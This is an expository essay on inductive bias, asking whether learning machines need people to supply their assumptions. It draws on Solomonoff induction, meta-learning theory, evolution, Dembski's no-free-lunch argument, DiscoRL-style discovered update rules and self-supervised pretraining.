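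In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Sterkenburg argued that Solomonoff's theory does not justify preferring simple explanations. One can describe the same predictors without mentioning program length, as mixtures that give some weight to every computable pattern. They succeed because they rule none of these patterns out, and their special assumption is that the true pattern is computable, rather than that it is simple.

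The regret bound is useful even for a short list of programs, although the theory does not specify which program an engineer should write. An equally weighted mixture of a million ordinary forecasting programs is computable if each program is. Whatever the data, its total log loss is at most 20 bits above that of the best program on the list. Adding candidates can therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, although each one takes time to run.

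### The choice of computer

Step 1 of the recipe was to choose a universal computer, and that choice affects the predictions, just as the choice between "green" and "grue" does in Goodman's puzzle. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a learner that has seen ten 0s. In an ordinary language such as Python, a program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s. On a "gruesome" computer, whose basic operations are different, the second program is shorter, so the learner may expect a 1 next.

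The standard reply is that any universal computer can run programs written for any other, given an interpreter. If the interpreter is 500 bits long, changing computers weakens the guarantee by at most about 500 bits. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Solomonoff induction eventually succeeds even with a terrible choice of computer.

But interpreters can be arbitrarily long. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe a universal computer that has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. A learner that uses it has no guarantee of making fewer than $m$ mistakes in its first $m$ predictions. If $m$ is a million, the guarantee in the worked example would still hold if the learner got all of its first million predictions wrong.

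A bad choice does more harm when the learner has to act. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a similar mixture of programs to choose the actions it expects to earn the most reward. They construct a prior under which AIXI is nearly certain that any departure from a particular routine will bring zero reward forever. AIXI follows the routine as long as it expects some reward from doing so. In one of their examples, AIXI earns a reward for each bit it guesses correctly, but it sticks to a routine that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than random guessing.

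An early bias is a greater risk for a system that gathers its own data by acting than for one that only predicts. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so its bias fades, but an agent learns only about what it tries, and AIXI never tries anything that could correct its belief. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can repair this, but the repaired agent must sometimes take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

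Neth argues that the two standard replies to critics of Solomonoff priors conflict. Defenders answer the objection that the choice of computer is arbitrary by saying that all Solomonoff priors almost surely converge as data accumulate. To the objection that the priors are incomputable, they reply that people can use approximations. But computable approximations need not converge, because each gives zero probability to some computable sequence that another may allow.

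Suppose one learner treats every bit as a fair coin toss, and a second does the same except that it gives a 1% probability to every bit being 0. After twenty 0s, the second learner assigns a probability of more than 99.9% to another 0. The first still assigns 50%, and would do so even after a billion 0s. Sterkenburg's argument implies that both can count as approximations of Solomonoff induction.

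This weakens the claim that the approach is objective. An engineer can still compare the two learners on data and keep the one that predicts better, but she is then assuming that its success will continue.

Ebtekar and colleagues reply that if the learner has access to a better language, the oracle can store an interpreter for it, and the learner then needs only a short pointer to that interpreter. A bad choice of computer therefore does much less harm in practice. Someone still has to choose the computer that reads the oracle, and they suggest one that is easy to build from physical processes. Leike and Hutter report that an earlier attempt to define a natural universal computer mathematically failed. Choosing a computer that is easy to build is sensible, but it remains an assumption, because nobody has derived it from logic alone.

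### Right-or-wrong scoring

Ebtekar and colleagues show that their guarantee fails when each prediction is simply right or wrong. A doctor who must either operate or not, for example, cannot hedge by operating with a probability of 60%. On the sequence that Putnam's construction produces, the learner gets all of its first million predictions wrong. One of the two simplest rules, "always 0" and "always 1", gets at least half of them right. The learner's regret is therefore at least 500,000, even though both rules have very short programs.

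They think such a sequence is unlikely to occur naturally, since building it would require knowing the incomputable prior. The result also doesn't affect the example of the 1,000-bit program, because each wrong guess there adds at least 1 bit of log loss. Guarantees about how often the learner guesses right fail on data that no short program generates, and a short program may still be right much more often than the learner on such data.

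### Do real networks prefer simple rules?

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether actual machines have such a preference and whether real data suit it. Without both, the theory would have little bearing on those machines.

They first tested whether a program can compress the labels in real datasets. A trained network that gives probabilities for the labels can also encode them, using about as many bits as its log loss. To this they added the size of the compressed network and of the decoding program. For most of the datasets, including tabular data and two standard collections of small images, the total was much smaller than a plain list of the labels. Random labels can almost never be compressed this much.

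Convolutional networks are designed for images and built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. Goldblum and colleagues then trained them on rows from tables about subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turning each row into a picture with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels now had no special connection, but the networks still predicted new cases well. A bound based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed came close to their actual error. This suggests that a general preference for simple rules mattered more here than the assumption about images.

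A third experiment used number sequences generated by simple formulas, such as $(2+i) \times i$, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the complexity of the sequence's shortest formula increased. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences higher probabilities than a much smaller version did.

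GPT-3 could have learned this preference from human writing, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained copies of an earlier model, GPT-2, with random parameters. They had these networks produce ten-bit sequences and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of its shortest repeating block. Sequences with short blocks, such as 0000000000 or 0101010101, came up exponentially more often than complex ones, and training on text strengthened this preference.

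Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured such a preference more directly in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They studied networks that learn Boolean functions, which give a yes-or-no answer to a set of yes-or-no inputs. Seven inputs already allow $2^{128}$ such functions. As Sterkenburg describes the method, they drew a network's parameters at random and recorded which function it computed. Functions that a standard compression method could describe briefly came up far more often, with probabilities roughly proportional to $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the compressed length.

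Mingard and colleagues then combined this prior with an estimate of how well functions of each complexity fit the data, and accurately predicted which functions networks find through ordinary training. They conclude that the preference for simple functions exactly offsets the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. There are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, so if each has a weight of about $2^{-K}$, every level of complexity starts with a similar total weight. With a much weaker preference, nearly all the weight would lie on complex functions, which can fit the training data and still be wrong everywhere else.

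Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but objects to treating the compression method as a proxy for universal simplicity. Any prior assigns higher probability to whatever is shorter in *some* code, so he thinks the result identifies one particular bias, and researchers still have to work out which data it suits. That seems right, but learners could do without a constant supply of human assumptions if a single bias worked on most of the problems that come up, even if it wasn't universal. The results on tables and pictures are evidence that such a bias exists.

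Simple rules can also be wrong. A network trained to tell water birds from land birds may rely only on water in the background, and then misclassify a duck on a lawn. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that engineers have struggled with for decades, and uses a small network to detect when a dataset allows such shortcuts. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest asking whether Solomonoff induction would make the same mistake given the same pictures. If it would, a better general-purpose algorithm won't help, and the learner needs more information, such as pictures of ducks on lawns.

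### Less built-in knowledge

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued that researchers gain nothing lasting by building their own ideas about thinking into AI systems. One of his examples, which Ebtekar and colleagues quote, is image recognition, where networks with only convolution and a few similar assumptions greatly outperformed earlier systems that relied on hand-written rules for finding informative features. Ebtekar and colleagues add that designs with even less built-in structure have largely replaced convolutional networks since the essay appeared. Goldblum and colleagues describe the same trend across fields, from separate hand-designed methods for text and images to one architecture, the transformer, for both.

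This history counts against Chollet's advice to build in the assumptions that infants start with, but it doesn't refute that advice, because the right assumptions might still greatly reduce the data needed. The history also covers only one kind of human input, the knowledge that designers build in. Designers put in less knowledge about images or language, but people may have partly made up for this by supplying more data.

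Inferring that a preference for simplicity will keep working because it has worked so far is itself an induction, so it is circular in the way Hume described. Ebtekar and colleagues raise this objection to the work of Goldblum and colleagues, and it applies to the other evidence in this section too. They offer their own theorem as a better foundation because it assumes nothing about the world, but it guarantees only that realistic rivals will not do much better, so the limit on justification remains.

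### How small could the bias be?

People often choose a different design for each problem, partly because small datasets seem to call for small networks. Goldblum and colleagues combined a small network with a large one and penalised the combination for relying on the large one. It did well on both small and large image datasets, so nobody had to choose between the two networks based on the amount of data.

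They also calculate what it would cost to automate the choice of design completely. Suppose a program tries 100 million designs and keeps the one that does best on 20,000 held-out examples. With 99% probability, they say, its error on new cases will be less than 3.4 percentage points above its error on those examples. The formula they use in fact gives an even smaller gap,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 10^8 + \ln 100}{2 \times 20{,}000}} \approx 0.024.$$

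They note that 280 characters of code, or 2,240 bits at eight bits per character, can specify an image-recognition network that performs nearly as well as the best. They say that tens of thousands of examples are enough to choose safely among all programs of that length. This is somewhat optimistic, because with 50,000 examples their formula allows a gap of about 12 percentage points between accuracy on those examples and accuracy on new data. Reducing the gap to 5 points takes about 311,000 examples, though many existing datasets are larger than that.

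People supplied more than the 280 characters. The characters use PyTorch, a large software library, and the network still needs a training procedure and labelled pictures. But the library and training procedure are general tools that people wrote once and have used for thousands of problems.

The number of examples needed also leaves out the computing needed to search for a good program. No computer could try all $2^{2240}$ programs of that length, and human designers found a good one without doing so. Their knowledge saved an enormous amount of computing, even though the resulting bias can be written in a few lines. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly argue that researchers worked out the transformer largely from mathematics and old data, so a learner in 1960 could in principle have found it too. They suggest that perhaps even Plato could have found it with unlimited computation.

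## Can a system learn its own inductive bias?

The researchers who designed the transformer had seen how earlier architectures performed on earlier problems. Meta-learning similarly lets a program draw on experience, by training it on many tasks in search of an inductive bias that will help with new ones.

The nineteen-number problem gives a small example. Suppose a learner knows that all its problems come from the same class of rules, but not whether that class is the straight lines or the rigged class, $x^3 - 4x^2 + ax + b$. On an earlier problem, it saw 1, 2 and 3 go to 5, 7 and 9. The line $2x + 3$ fits those values, and no rule in the rigged class does. The learner can therefore discard the rigged class, and when it later sees 4 go to 4 and 8 go to 8, it predicts that 0 goes to 0. Without the earlier problem, it could not have chosen between the classes even from the three original observations.

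### Sharing the cost among tasks

The standard analysis is Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011), first published in 2000. Its central assumption is that the tasks come from an environment, a source that produces related tasks with fixed probabilities. In handwriting recognition, for example, each task is to tell one character, such as A, from all the others. A program that first straightens tilted characters will do better on all these tasks.

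An ordinary learner looks for a rule within a hypothesis class. Baxter's learner looks for the class:

1. It starts with a family of hypothesis classes.
2. It receives $m$ examples of each of $n$ tasks.
3. For each class in the family, it finds the rule that best fits each task and averages the errors of those rules.
4. It keeps the class with the lowest average error and uses it on later tasks.

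Baxter applies this to neural networks in which all tasks share one set of features, such as detectors for strokes and curves. The features have $W$ parameters. Each task also has $k$ parameters of its own, which combine the features into an answer. For a fixed accuracy, and leaving out constant factors, the number of examples needed per task is

$$m \approx k + \frac{W}{n}.$$

A learner needs roughly as many examples as it has parameters to set. Each task has to pay for its own $k$ parameters, but the $n$ tasks split the cost of the shared ones. With $k = 10$ and $W = 10{,}000$, the numbers are:

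| Tasks | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,010 | 10,010 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 110 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |

If the learner treated the thousand tasks separately, it would need about 10 million examples. For networks with yes-or-no features, Baxter also proves a nearly matching lower bound, so no method using such networks can succeed with far fewer examples on every set of tasks.

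A learner with good features needs only about ten examples to learn a new task. But it must first train on enough tasks to make it likely that its features will suit new ones. Baxter's upper bound on that number of tasks is proportional to $W$, and here it is about 10,000. Far fewer may be enough in practice. In an experiment that Baxter describes, a network learned features with several hundred thousand parameters from only 400 Japanese characters, and the features worked for some 2,600 characters that were not in its training set.

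The guarantee covers only the average error across tasks from the same environment. If the chosen class contains rules with an average error of 1%, up to a tenth of new tasks could still have an error of 10% or more.

### The regress of biases

Somebody or something still has to supply Baxter's learner with the family of classes. Baxter calls the choice of family the learner's hyper-bias, and considers the objection that it may be as hard to choose as a bias. Baxter replies that it is often far easier. Finding the right features for an unfamiliar kind of problem can take a lot of trial and error, but to set up the meta-learner, a person need only provide a flexible network that could represent good features. The family can be too flexible, however. If it consists of a single class that contains every possible function, the learner has nothing to narrow down.

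The hyper-bias is unavoidable, because the counting argument about unseen inputs also applies to unseen problems. Ebtekar and colleagues treat the sequence of problems as another target function, which maps each problem's place in the sequence to that problem's own function. There are $19^{19}$ functions, or about $2 \times 10^{24}$, from nineteen inputs to nineteen outputs. If a learner has completely solved nine problems and all nine were straight lines, every one of the $19^{19}$ functions is still possible for the tenth, and only 361 of them are straight lines.

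This is consistent with Baxter's theorem, which guarantees only that a class which does well on enough past tasks will do about as well on new tasks from the same environment. If the environment produced every function equally often, the theorem would still hold, but no small class would do well on the past tasks. In the example with two classes, the old problem was informative only because the learner knew the next problem would come from the same class.

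Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost, who proposed the "weak assumption of machine learning", asked in 2005 whether the no-free-lunch theorems rule out meta-learning. *Do you believe in induction?*, a blog post about a workshop talk by Provost, points out that people can test which algorithms do well on the problems they actually meet. An algorithm's success on the last hundred problems may not be evidence that it will succeed on the next one, but the same doubt applies to predicting from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow. In *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem*, Liu and Guyon (2021) make a similar assumption, that all tasks come from one source, when they ask how a program that recommends algorithms could "defeat" the theorem.

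Meta-learning therefore does not change the limit on justification that Hume identified. The argument that machines need people also requires that either the first bias is too large for anything but a person to supply, or people have to keep renewing it.

Whether a learner seems to need its bias supplied once or continually depends partly on its statistical method. Ebtekar and colleagues contrast Bayesian and frequentist statistics. A Bayesian states a prior at the start, and a fixed formula then determines every conclusion, which makes the method easy to automate. A frequentist tests one hypothesis after another, so the bias enters gradually, through the choice of what to test next. This suits human scientists, who often cannot write down everything they believe in advance. But a person need not keep proposing the hypotheses, because a program could generate them in order of length, following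 a rule that somebody wrote once.

### When other tasks cannot help

Even with good features, Baxter's learner needs about $k$ examples of each new task. Data from other tasks might replace some of these too, if the tasks are similar enough. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) studies a seemingly easy case, in which the same rule is best for every task and the tasks differ only in how often each kind of input comes up and how noisy the labels are. A learner that knows which datasets are informative can improve as the number of tasks grows. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that no learner can guarantee this improvement from the examples alone if the number of examples per task stays fixed.

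In an invented example, a learner wants to know whether a symptom indicates a certain disease, and 100,010 hospitals send it three records each. At ten careful hospitals, every record points to the right answer. At the other 100,000, a record points to the right answer 50.01% of the time. The learner cannot identify the careful hospitals by looking for three records that agree, because about 25,000 of the other hospitals will also send three that agree, about half of them on the wrong answer. A majority vote over all the records is right only about 57% of the time. If the learner knew which ten hospitals were careful, it could get the right answer from their thirty records alone.

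The missing information can be modest. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that a ranking of the tasks by how close they are to the target task is enough for a simple method to do nearly as well as possible. A person who knows the hospitals could supply a ranking. If conditions change slowly, the tasks can also be ranked by date, because the most recent data are usually the closest. The learner can manage without a ranking if the labels have little noise, in which case it can pool the data. It can also manage without one if no more than a fixed share of the tasks are far from the target.

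Their proof relied on each task having so few examples that a learner could not judge any single dataset by itself. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, remove that condition and prove a similar result for any number of examples per task. They conclude that a method that does better in all such cases needs information beyond the data, such as which datasets are less contaminated. But the number of tasks in their construction grows exponentially with the number of examples per task, reaching about $10^{43}$ tasks at 100 examples each. The theorem therefore does not rule out a learner doing very well on a few thousand large datasets.

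### Evolution as a learner

People are strong learners, and no person supplied their first inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore use evolution as a test case. Microbes billions of years ago presumably knew very little, so evolution comes close to learning from complete ignorance.

Their toy model has an infinite population of creatures, each of which computes a fixed function on the nineteen numbers. Each day the creatures receive one input, and a creature survives only if its function returns that input unchanged. On the first three days the inputs are 4, 8 and 11. All the survivors give the right answers for those inputs, and the question is whether more of them will survive the fourth day than chance would predict.

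If the original population contained every function equally often, the survivors will do no better on new inputs than the population did on the first day. Again, only one in nineteen will survive. Selection here changes the population exactly as Bayes' rule changes a prior, and updating a uniform prior over functions does not change its predictions for unseen inputs.

Now suppose instead that a share $s$ of the original creatures compute $f_1(x) = x$, and the rest are spread evenly over all functions. Each new input kills eighteen out of nineteen of the rest and none of the creatures that compute $f_1$, so after $t$ days those creatures make up a share of about

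$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,19^{-t}}.$$

If $s$ is one in a million, they make up less than 1% of the population after three days, 71% after five, and 98% after six. If $s$ were one in a trillion, reaching the same shares would take only about five days longer.

The first bias can therefore be weak and still take over quickly, because the time this takes grows only logarithmically as the bias gets weaker. But there must be some initial bias. Even a one-in-a-million share for $f_1$ is about $2 \times 10^{18}$ times its share in a uniform population.

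Ebtekar and colleagues attribute the head start to chemistry. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, perhaps even in the primordial soup, and a simple circuit forms by chance more often than a complicated one. The functions that simple circuits compute, such as $f_1$, would therefore have been much more common than others from the beginning. This bias helps only if survival depends on such functions. Nobody needs to have arranged this match between the bias and the world, but the model does not explain why it holds.

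The toy model has no mutation, because its infinite population starts with all the variety it needs. This makes it a poor guide to a changing world. If survival began to depend on a different function, the creatures that computed it might already have died out on the first day. Real organisms keep producing new variants through copying errors, which also require no designer.

Evolution therefore counts heavily against step 4 of the argument, the claim that the outside source of bias must be people who keep supplying it. If every learner needed a person to provide its assumptions, the first people could not have learned anything. But evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, so it does not show that the process can be fast or efficient. An engineer can pass on some of the resulting bias in an afternoon.

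### Dembski's designer

William Dembski had already used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that evolution itself needed outside help. Dembski is a leading proponent of intelligent design, the view that natural processes cannot have produced complex organisms without an intelligent agent. Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, sets out the argument of Dembski's 2002 book *No Free Lunch*:

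1. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and there are roughly $10^{1{,}800{,}000{,}000}$ sequences of up to that length. A blind search would almost certainly never find one that produces a complex animal.
2. By the search theorem, no method does better than blind search on average over all fitness landscapes. A fitness landscape assigns each genome a number for how well its owner survives and reproduces.
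3. If the real landscape is typical of that average, evolution cannot have produced complex animals.
4. If the real landscape is not typical, an intelligent designer must have set it up.

Häggström, a mathematical statistician, accepts the first three steps but argues that the real landscape is nothing like a typical one and that the fourth step does not follow. If all landscapes are equally likely, the fitness of each genome is independent of the others. Changing a single letter of a healthy person's DNA would then be as bad as replacing the whole genome with a random one. People carry new mutations, so none of us would be alive. Real landscapes are clustered, meaning that similar genomes usually have similar fitness, so a search by small steps can make progress.

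The fourth step assumes that only a designer could explain clustering. Häggström replies that there is no special reason to treat the uniform distribution as nature's default, and that it is seldom a good model of a physical or biological system. Clustering is an example of the ordinary fact that similar causes tend to have similar effects. For instance, most single-letter mutations in people make no detectable difference, because most human DNA does not code for anything.

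Häggström uses a thought experiment to answer a possible defence of Dembski, that it is fair to count every landscape equally when we do not know which is real. Suppose biologists measured the fitness of a thousand pairs of neighbouring genomes and found that it was nearly always similar within a pair but varied widely between pairs. Anyone would conclude that the landscape is clustered. Under the uniform model, however, those measurements would provide no information about the rest of the landscape, because the model gives clustered landscapes so little weight that no evidence could reveal one.

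Dembski also developed a regress argument. In *Searching large spaces*, he argues that a successful search depends on added information, which must itself come from a "search for a search" that is exponentially harder than the original search. Dembski and Robert Marks extended the argument in *The Search for a Search* (2010). A blind search through all possible search methods would indeed be hopeless, but physics and chemistry do not make all methods equally likely, just as they do not make all landscapes equally likely.

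The argument about machines has the same form. In both cases a learner needs information that its data do not contain, and the conclusion is that a particular kind of intelligent being must have supplied it. Häggström points out that a designer moves the problem of complexity back a step, because one can then ask who designed the designer. One can ask the same about the engineer. The cases differ because everyone agrees that engineers exist and supply assumptions to today's machines. But that is a fact about how people build machines now, and it does not follow from the theorems.

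### Learning rules that machines found

Machines have recently taken over part of the engineer's work that used to take years of research. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, and an update rule determines how experience changes the agent's network. People invented the standard rules by trial and error. In a *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind described a method that lets a machine find such a rule, which they call DiscoRL.

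1. A neural network, the meta-network, plays the part of the update rule. It starts with random parameters, so at first its instructions are useless.
2. A large population of agents trains at the same time, each in its own game. The meta-network receives an agent's rewards and predictions, and its output sets the direction in which the agent's own network should change.
3. The system estimates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' later performance, and adjusts the meta-network accordingly.
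4. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

The agents also make some predictions that nobody assigned a meaning to. Oh and colleagues found that these came to carry information about events in the near future, such as large rewards.

A version called Disco57 learned from 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that it scored 13.86 on those games, higher than any earlier human-designed rule. The score is an average over the middle half of the games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The frozen rule also worked in two collections of games that were not used to discover it. When Oh and colleagues added those collections to the training, the resulting rule, Disco103, was stronger and also worked in other games such as NetHack,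 whose screens and controls are very different. The rule improved as the number and variety of training games increased, as one would expect from Baxter's analysis.

People still designed the 103 games and their rewards, the architectures of the agents and the meta-network, and the procedure for adjusting the meta-network. They also provided 2,048 specialised processor cores for 60 hours. But nobody had to write a new update rule for NetHack. The discovery process replaced the human design of the update rule, and most of the remaining human input came before the rule was finished.

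In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tried to replace the human-designed games as well. In each new game, a network with random parameters determines how the agent's actions change its situation. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent copies a strategy defined by a second random network, and half on a third random network's score for the new situation. Gaspard trained a meta-network on sixteen of these games, then tested it on those sixteen, four more of the same kind and six human-designed games.

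The trained rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games. On the four new random games, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, a standard human-designed algorithm. It did worse on the human games, scoring below DQN on all six and below Disco103 on five. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the untrained rule scored −185, Gaspard's rule scored 47, Disco103 scored 94 and DQN scored 188.

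Random games therefore contain something worth learning, but this was a single run in which Gaspard's agents took about 225 million steps in all, compared with about 34 billion for DiscoRL's Disco57. The experiment therefore can't show whether human-designed games are better to learn from. The random games also reflected human assumptions. Gaspard chose the kind of networks that generate them, made the situation change gradually in many of them, and used a variant of DQN to discard games in which learning gave no advantage over simple patterns of action.

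Other projects use language models to write learning algorithms as code. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) searches only for the update rule and keeps the agent's architecture, the optimiser and the training loop fixed. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) extends the search to several components of a working program. These systems start with a much richer bias than DiscoRL's random meta-network because language models have learned from human writing.

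A bias that a machine learns can also be too narrow. Disco103 was learned from games in which each agent learns alone, and *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) treats it as an open question how well the rule works with a teammate who is also learning. In *DiscoGen* (2026), an automatic system wrote instructions for a language model that was meant to improve learning algorithms. After practising on a single task, the system produced advice full of details about two Atari games, including a warning that a network with 256 hidden units could do worse at Freeway. Baxter had warned that a bias learned from one task is likely to suit only that task. The remedy is to learn from more tasks, and *DiscoGen* describes a way to generate them automatically.

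## Does self-supervised pretraining replace human assumptions?

Baxter's meta-learner needed someone to divide its experience into tasks and label the examples in each. Self-supervised learning doesn't need anyone to label examples. If a program hides the last word of "The cat sat on the mat" and the learner has to predict it, the correct answer is "mat", which the person who wrote the sentence supplied unintentionally.

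### Prediction without labels

A language model trains by repeating a short routine:

1. The training program shows the network the beginning of a passage and hides the rest.
2. The network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
3. The program calculates the log loss from the probability that the network gave to the real next word.
4. It changes the network's parameters slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss.

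Other systems hide a word in the middle of a sentence or a patch of a picture and train the network to fill it in, or add noise and train the network to remove it. The hidden part may be trivial, but predicting it well requires some knowledge of how the parts of the data are related. A network that often predicts the last word of "She poured the tea into her" must have learned some grammar and something about cups.

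Engineers use the trained network in two main ways. They can continue its training on a modest number of labelled examples of a new task, or they can leave its parameters unchanged and put the examples in the prompt. The second method relies on in-context learning, the network's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. Given "4 gives 4, 8 gives 8, 11 gives 11, 0 gives", it may well continue with 0, although nobody trained it on the nineteen-number problem.

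### The trained network as a prior

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) analyse a simplified version of this in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*. Their setup generates each pretraining prompt by randomly drawing a type of task, such as fitting a straight line, then a particular function of that type, and then some inputs with noisy outputs. The network learns to predict each output from the examples before it.

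Many functions in the lottery may fit a given prompt. Weight each by how probable the lottery and the prompt together make it, and let $\mu$ be the weighted average of their answers to the next question. If $f$ is the true answer and $M$ is the network's prediction, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-M)^2\right] = (M-\mu)^2 + \text{Var}(f).$$

Suppose that after the three observations in the nineteen-number problem, functions with 90% of the weight send 0 to 0 and the rest send it to 9. If we treat these outputs as ordinary numbers, their mean $\mu$ is 0.9 and their variance is 7.29. A network that predicts 0 has an expected squared error of 8.1. One that predicts 0.9 has an expected squared error of 7.29, the lowest any network can achieve without another example.

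Pretraining can therefore shrink only the first term, which Wakayama and Suzuki call the Bayes gap. The gap vanishes when the network's answer matches the one Bayes' rule gives with the mix of pretraining tasks as the prior. In this sense, that mix becomes the network's prior, although nobody writes it down as one.

The second term shrinks as the prompt gets longer. Part of it comes from not knowing which type of task the prompt contains, and Wakayama and Suzuki show that this part falls exponentially with the number of examples $k$. If the true type makes up a share $\alpha$ of the lottery, their bound contains the term

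$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,e^{-Dk/2},$$

where $D$ measures how clearly each example distinguishes the true type from the others. Making a type a million times rarer therefore costs only about $28/D$ more examples. As in the toy model of evolution, a tiny initial share is enough, but if the share is zero, no number of examples will help.

A real network also has to meet a type of task during training before it can learn to recognise it. Wakayama and Suzuki's bound on the Bayes gap includes the terms

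$$\frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors, for $N$ pretraining prompts of $p$ examples each and a network with $m$ learned features. Longer prompts reduce the first term but not the second, so they can't make up for having seen too few tasks.

They proved this bound for a simplified transformer that averages its examples. They then trained a network with the GPT-2 architecture on a mix of linear and non-linear problems. After a few examples, its error came close to that of a predictor given the type of problem in advance.

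Like Baxter's analysis, this one assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the old ones. Ordinary text also isn't a series of independent examples of one function. The theory clearly explains how a fixed network can learn from its prompt, but it doesn't establish whether the prior suits the world.

### Choosing what to hide

Yann LeCun expected self-supervised learning to succeed first with video. In the conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains why text turned out to be much easier. A language has a finite number of words, so a network can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible frame of a video, and much of what appears in the next frame can't be predicted from the earlier ones. If a camera pans across a room, the frames so far may give no clue to the pattern on the next wall.

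LeCun's remedy is to predict an abstract summary of the next frame that leaves out the unpredictable details, much as the ideal gas law predicts pressure from temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. Because the network learns the summary and the predictor together, it could make prediction trivial by giving every input the same summary. Designers have to prevent this, and their method affects which details the summary keeps.

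In contrastive learning, designers make the choice more openly. The training program makes two altered versions of each picture, such as by cropping it or changing its colours. It trains the network to give the two versions similar representations (lists of numbers that later programs can use) and to give different pictures different ones. If the program changes colours, the network learns to ignore colour, which helps with recognising makes of car but makes it harder to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Similarly, mirroring pictures works well for photographs of cats but not for letters, because it turns a b into a d.

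Nobody labels the pictures in this process, but the engineer who chooses the alterations in effect trains the network to treat a green tomato and a red one as the same thing, and to disregard such color differences in every other picture too.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

A disentangled representation has one component for each factor that produces the data, such as an object's size, colour or position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no unsupervised method can learn such a representation without inductive biases about both the models and the data. This counts against the more ambitious hope that networks would discover these factors by themselves.

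A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose every picture contains a disc whose size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ vary independently, each following a standard bell curve. Now define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

These two mixtures also vary independently and follow the same bell curve. A program that starts from $u_1$ and $u_2$ can produce the same pictures, equally often, as one that starts from size and brightness. So even an unlimited supply of pictures can't show which pair is real. As with "green" and "grue", each pair looks artificial to someone who starts from the other.

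Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to see how much this mattered in practice. The methods did enforce the properties their loss functions encouraged, but without some supervision there seemed to be no way to identify the models that had separated the factors well. Disentangled representations also did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks.

That last finding means the impossibility result limits autonomous learning less than it seems to. A learner that describes discs by $u_1$ and $u_2$ loses no information and can predict the next picture as well as one that uses size and brightness. It needs help only if someone wants the description in those terms.

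In contrastive learning, the network's own bias also matters. Earlier theories treated the network as a black box and tried to explain its success by the loss it minimises. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi et al., 2022) uses simple experiments and theoretical examples to argue that such explanations are incomplete. If altered versions of different pictures never look alike, a flexible enough network can reach the lowest possible loss by placing each pair of versions of the same picture together, even if it scatters the pairs at random and puts a spaniel beside a lorry, far from other spaniels. The loss therefore cannot explain why trained networks usually do better than that.

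HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, then built a theory that includes the architecture. They showed that a network of limited capacity recovers the groupings in the data that suit its architecture and misses many others that are equally present. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) showed that when the training pairs do not vary enough, the contrastive loss fails to recover the underlying structure, however much data the network is trained on, unless designers also constrain the network.

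More data of the same kind therefore can't replace the missing assumption, but more varied data might, because the failure arises from how the pairs vary. A system that gathers its own observations could search for variety without a person telling it where to look.

### The human record

Most of a language model's prior, including its preference for "green" over "grue", comes from what people have written. Outside philosophy, people often write "green" and hardly ever write "grue", so a model trained on their text learns human categories along with the language.

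The books, code and conversations used in pretraining are an enormous amount of human input, of the kind classed earlier as data. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) see this input as the main advantage of language models over networks trained on artificial data. Because people wrote the text, its patterns suit the tasks people want done.

But people wrote this text before training began, and mostly for other people to read. When someone asks a trained model to turn a recipe into a sonnet, nobody has to supply a new assumption about recipes or sonnets. Step 4 of the argument requires people to keep supplying the bias as new problems arise. A pretrained model is a counterexample for problems within the range of the human record. Outside that range, it needs new information, some of which a thermometer or telescope can provide.

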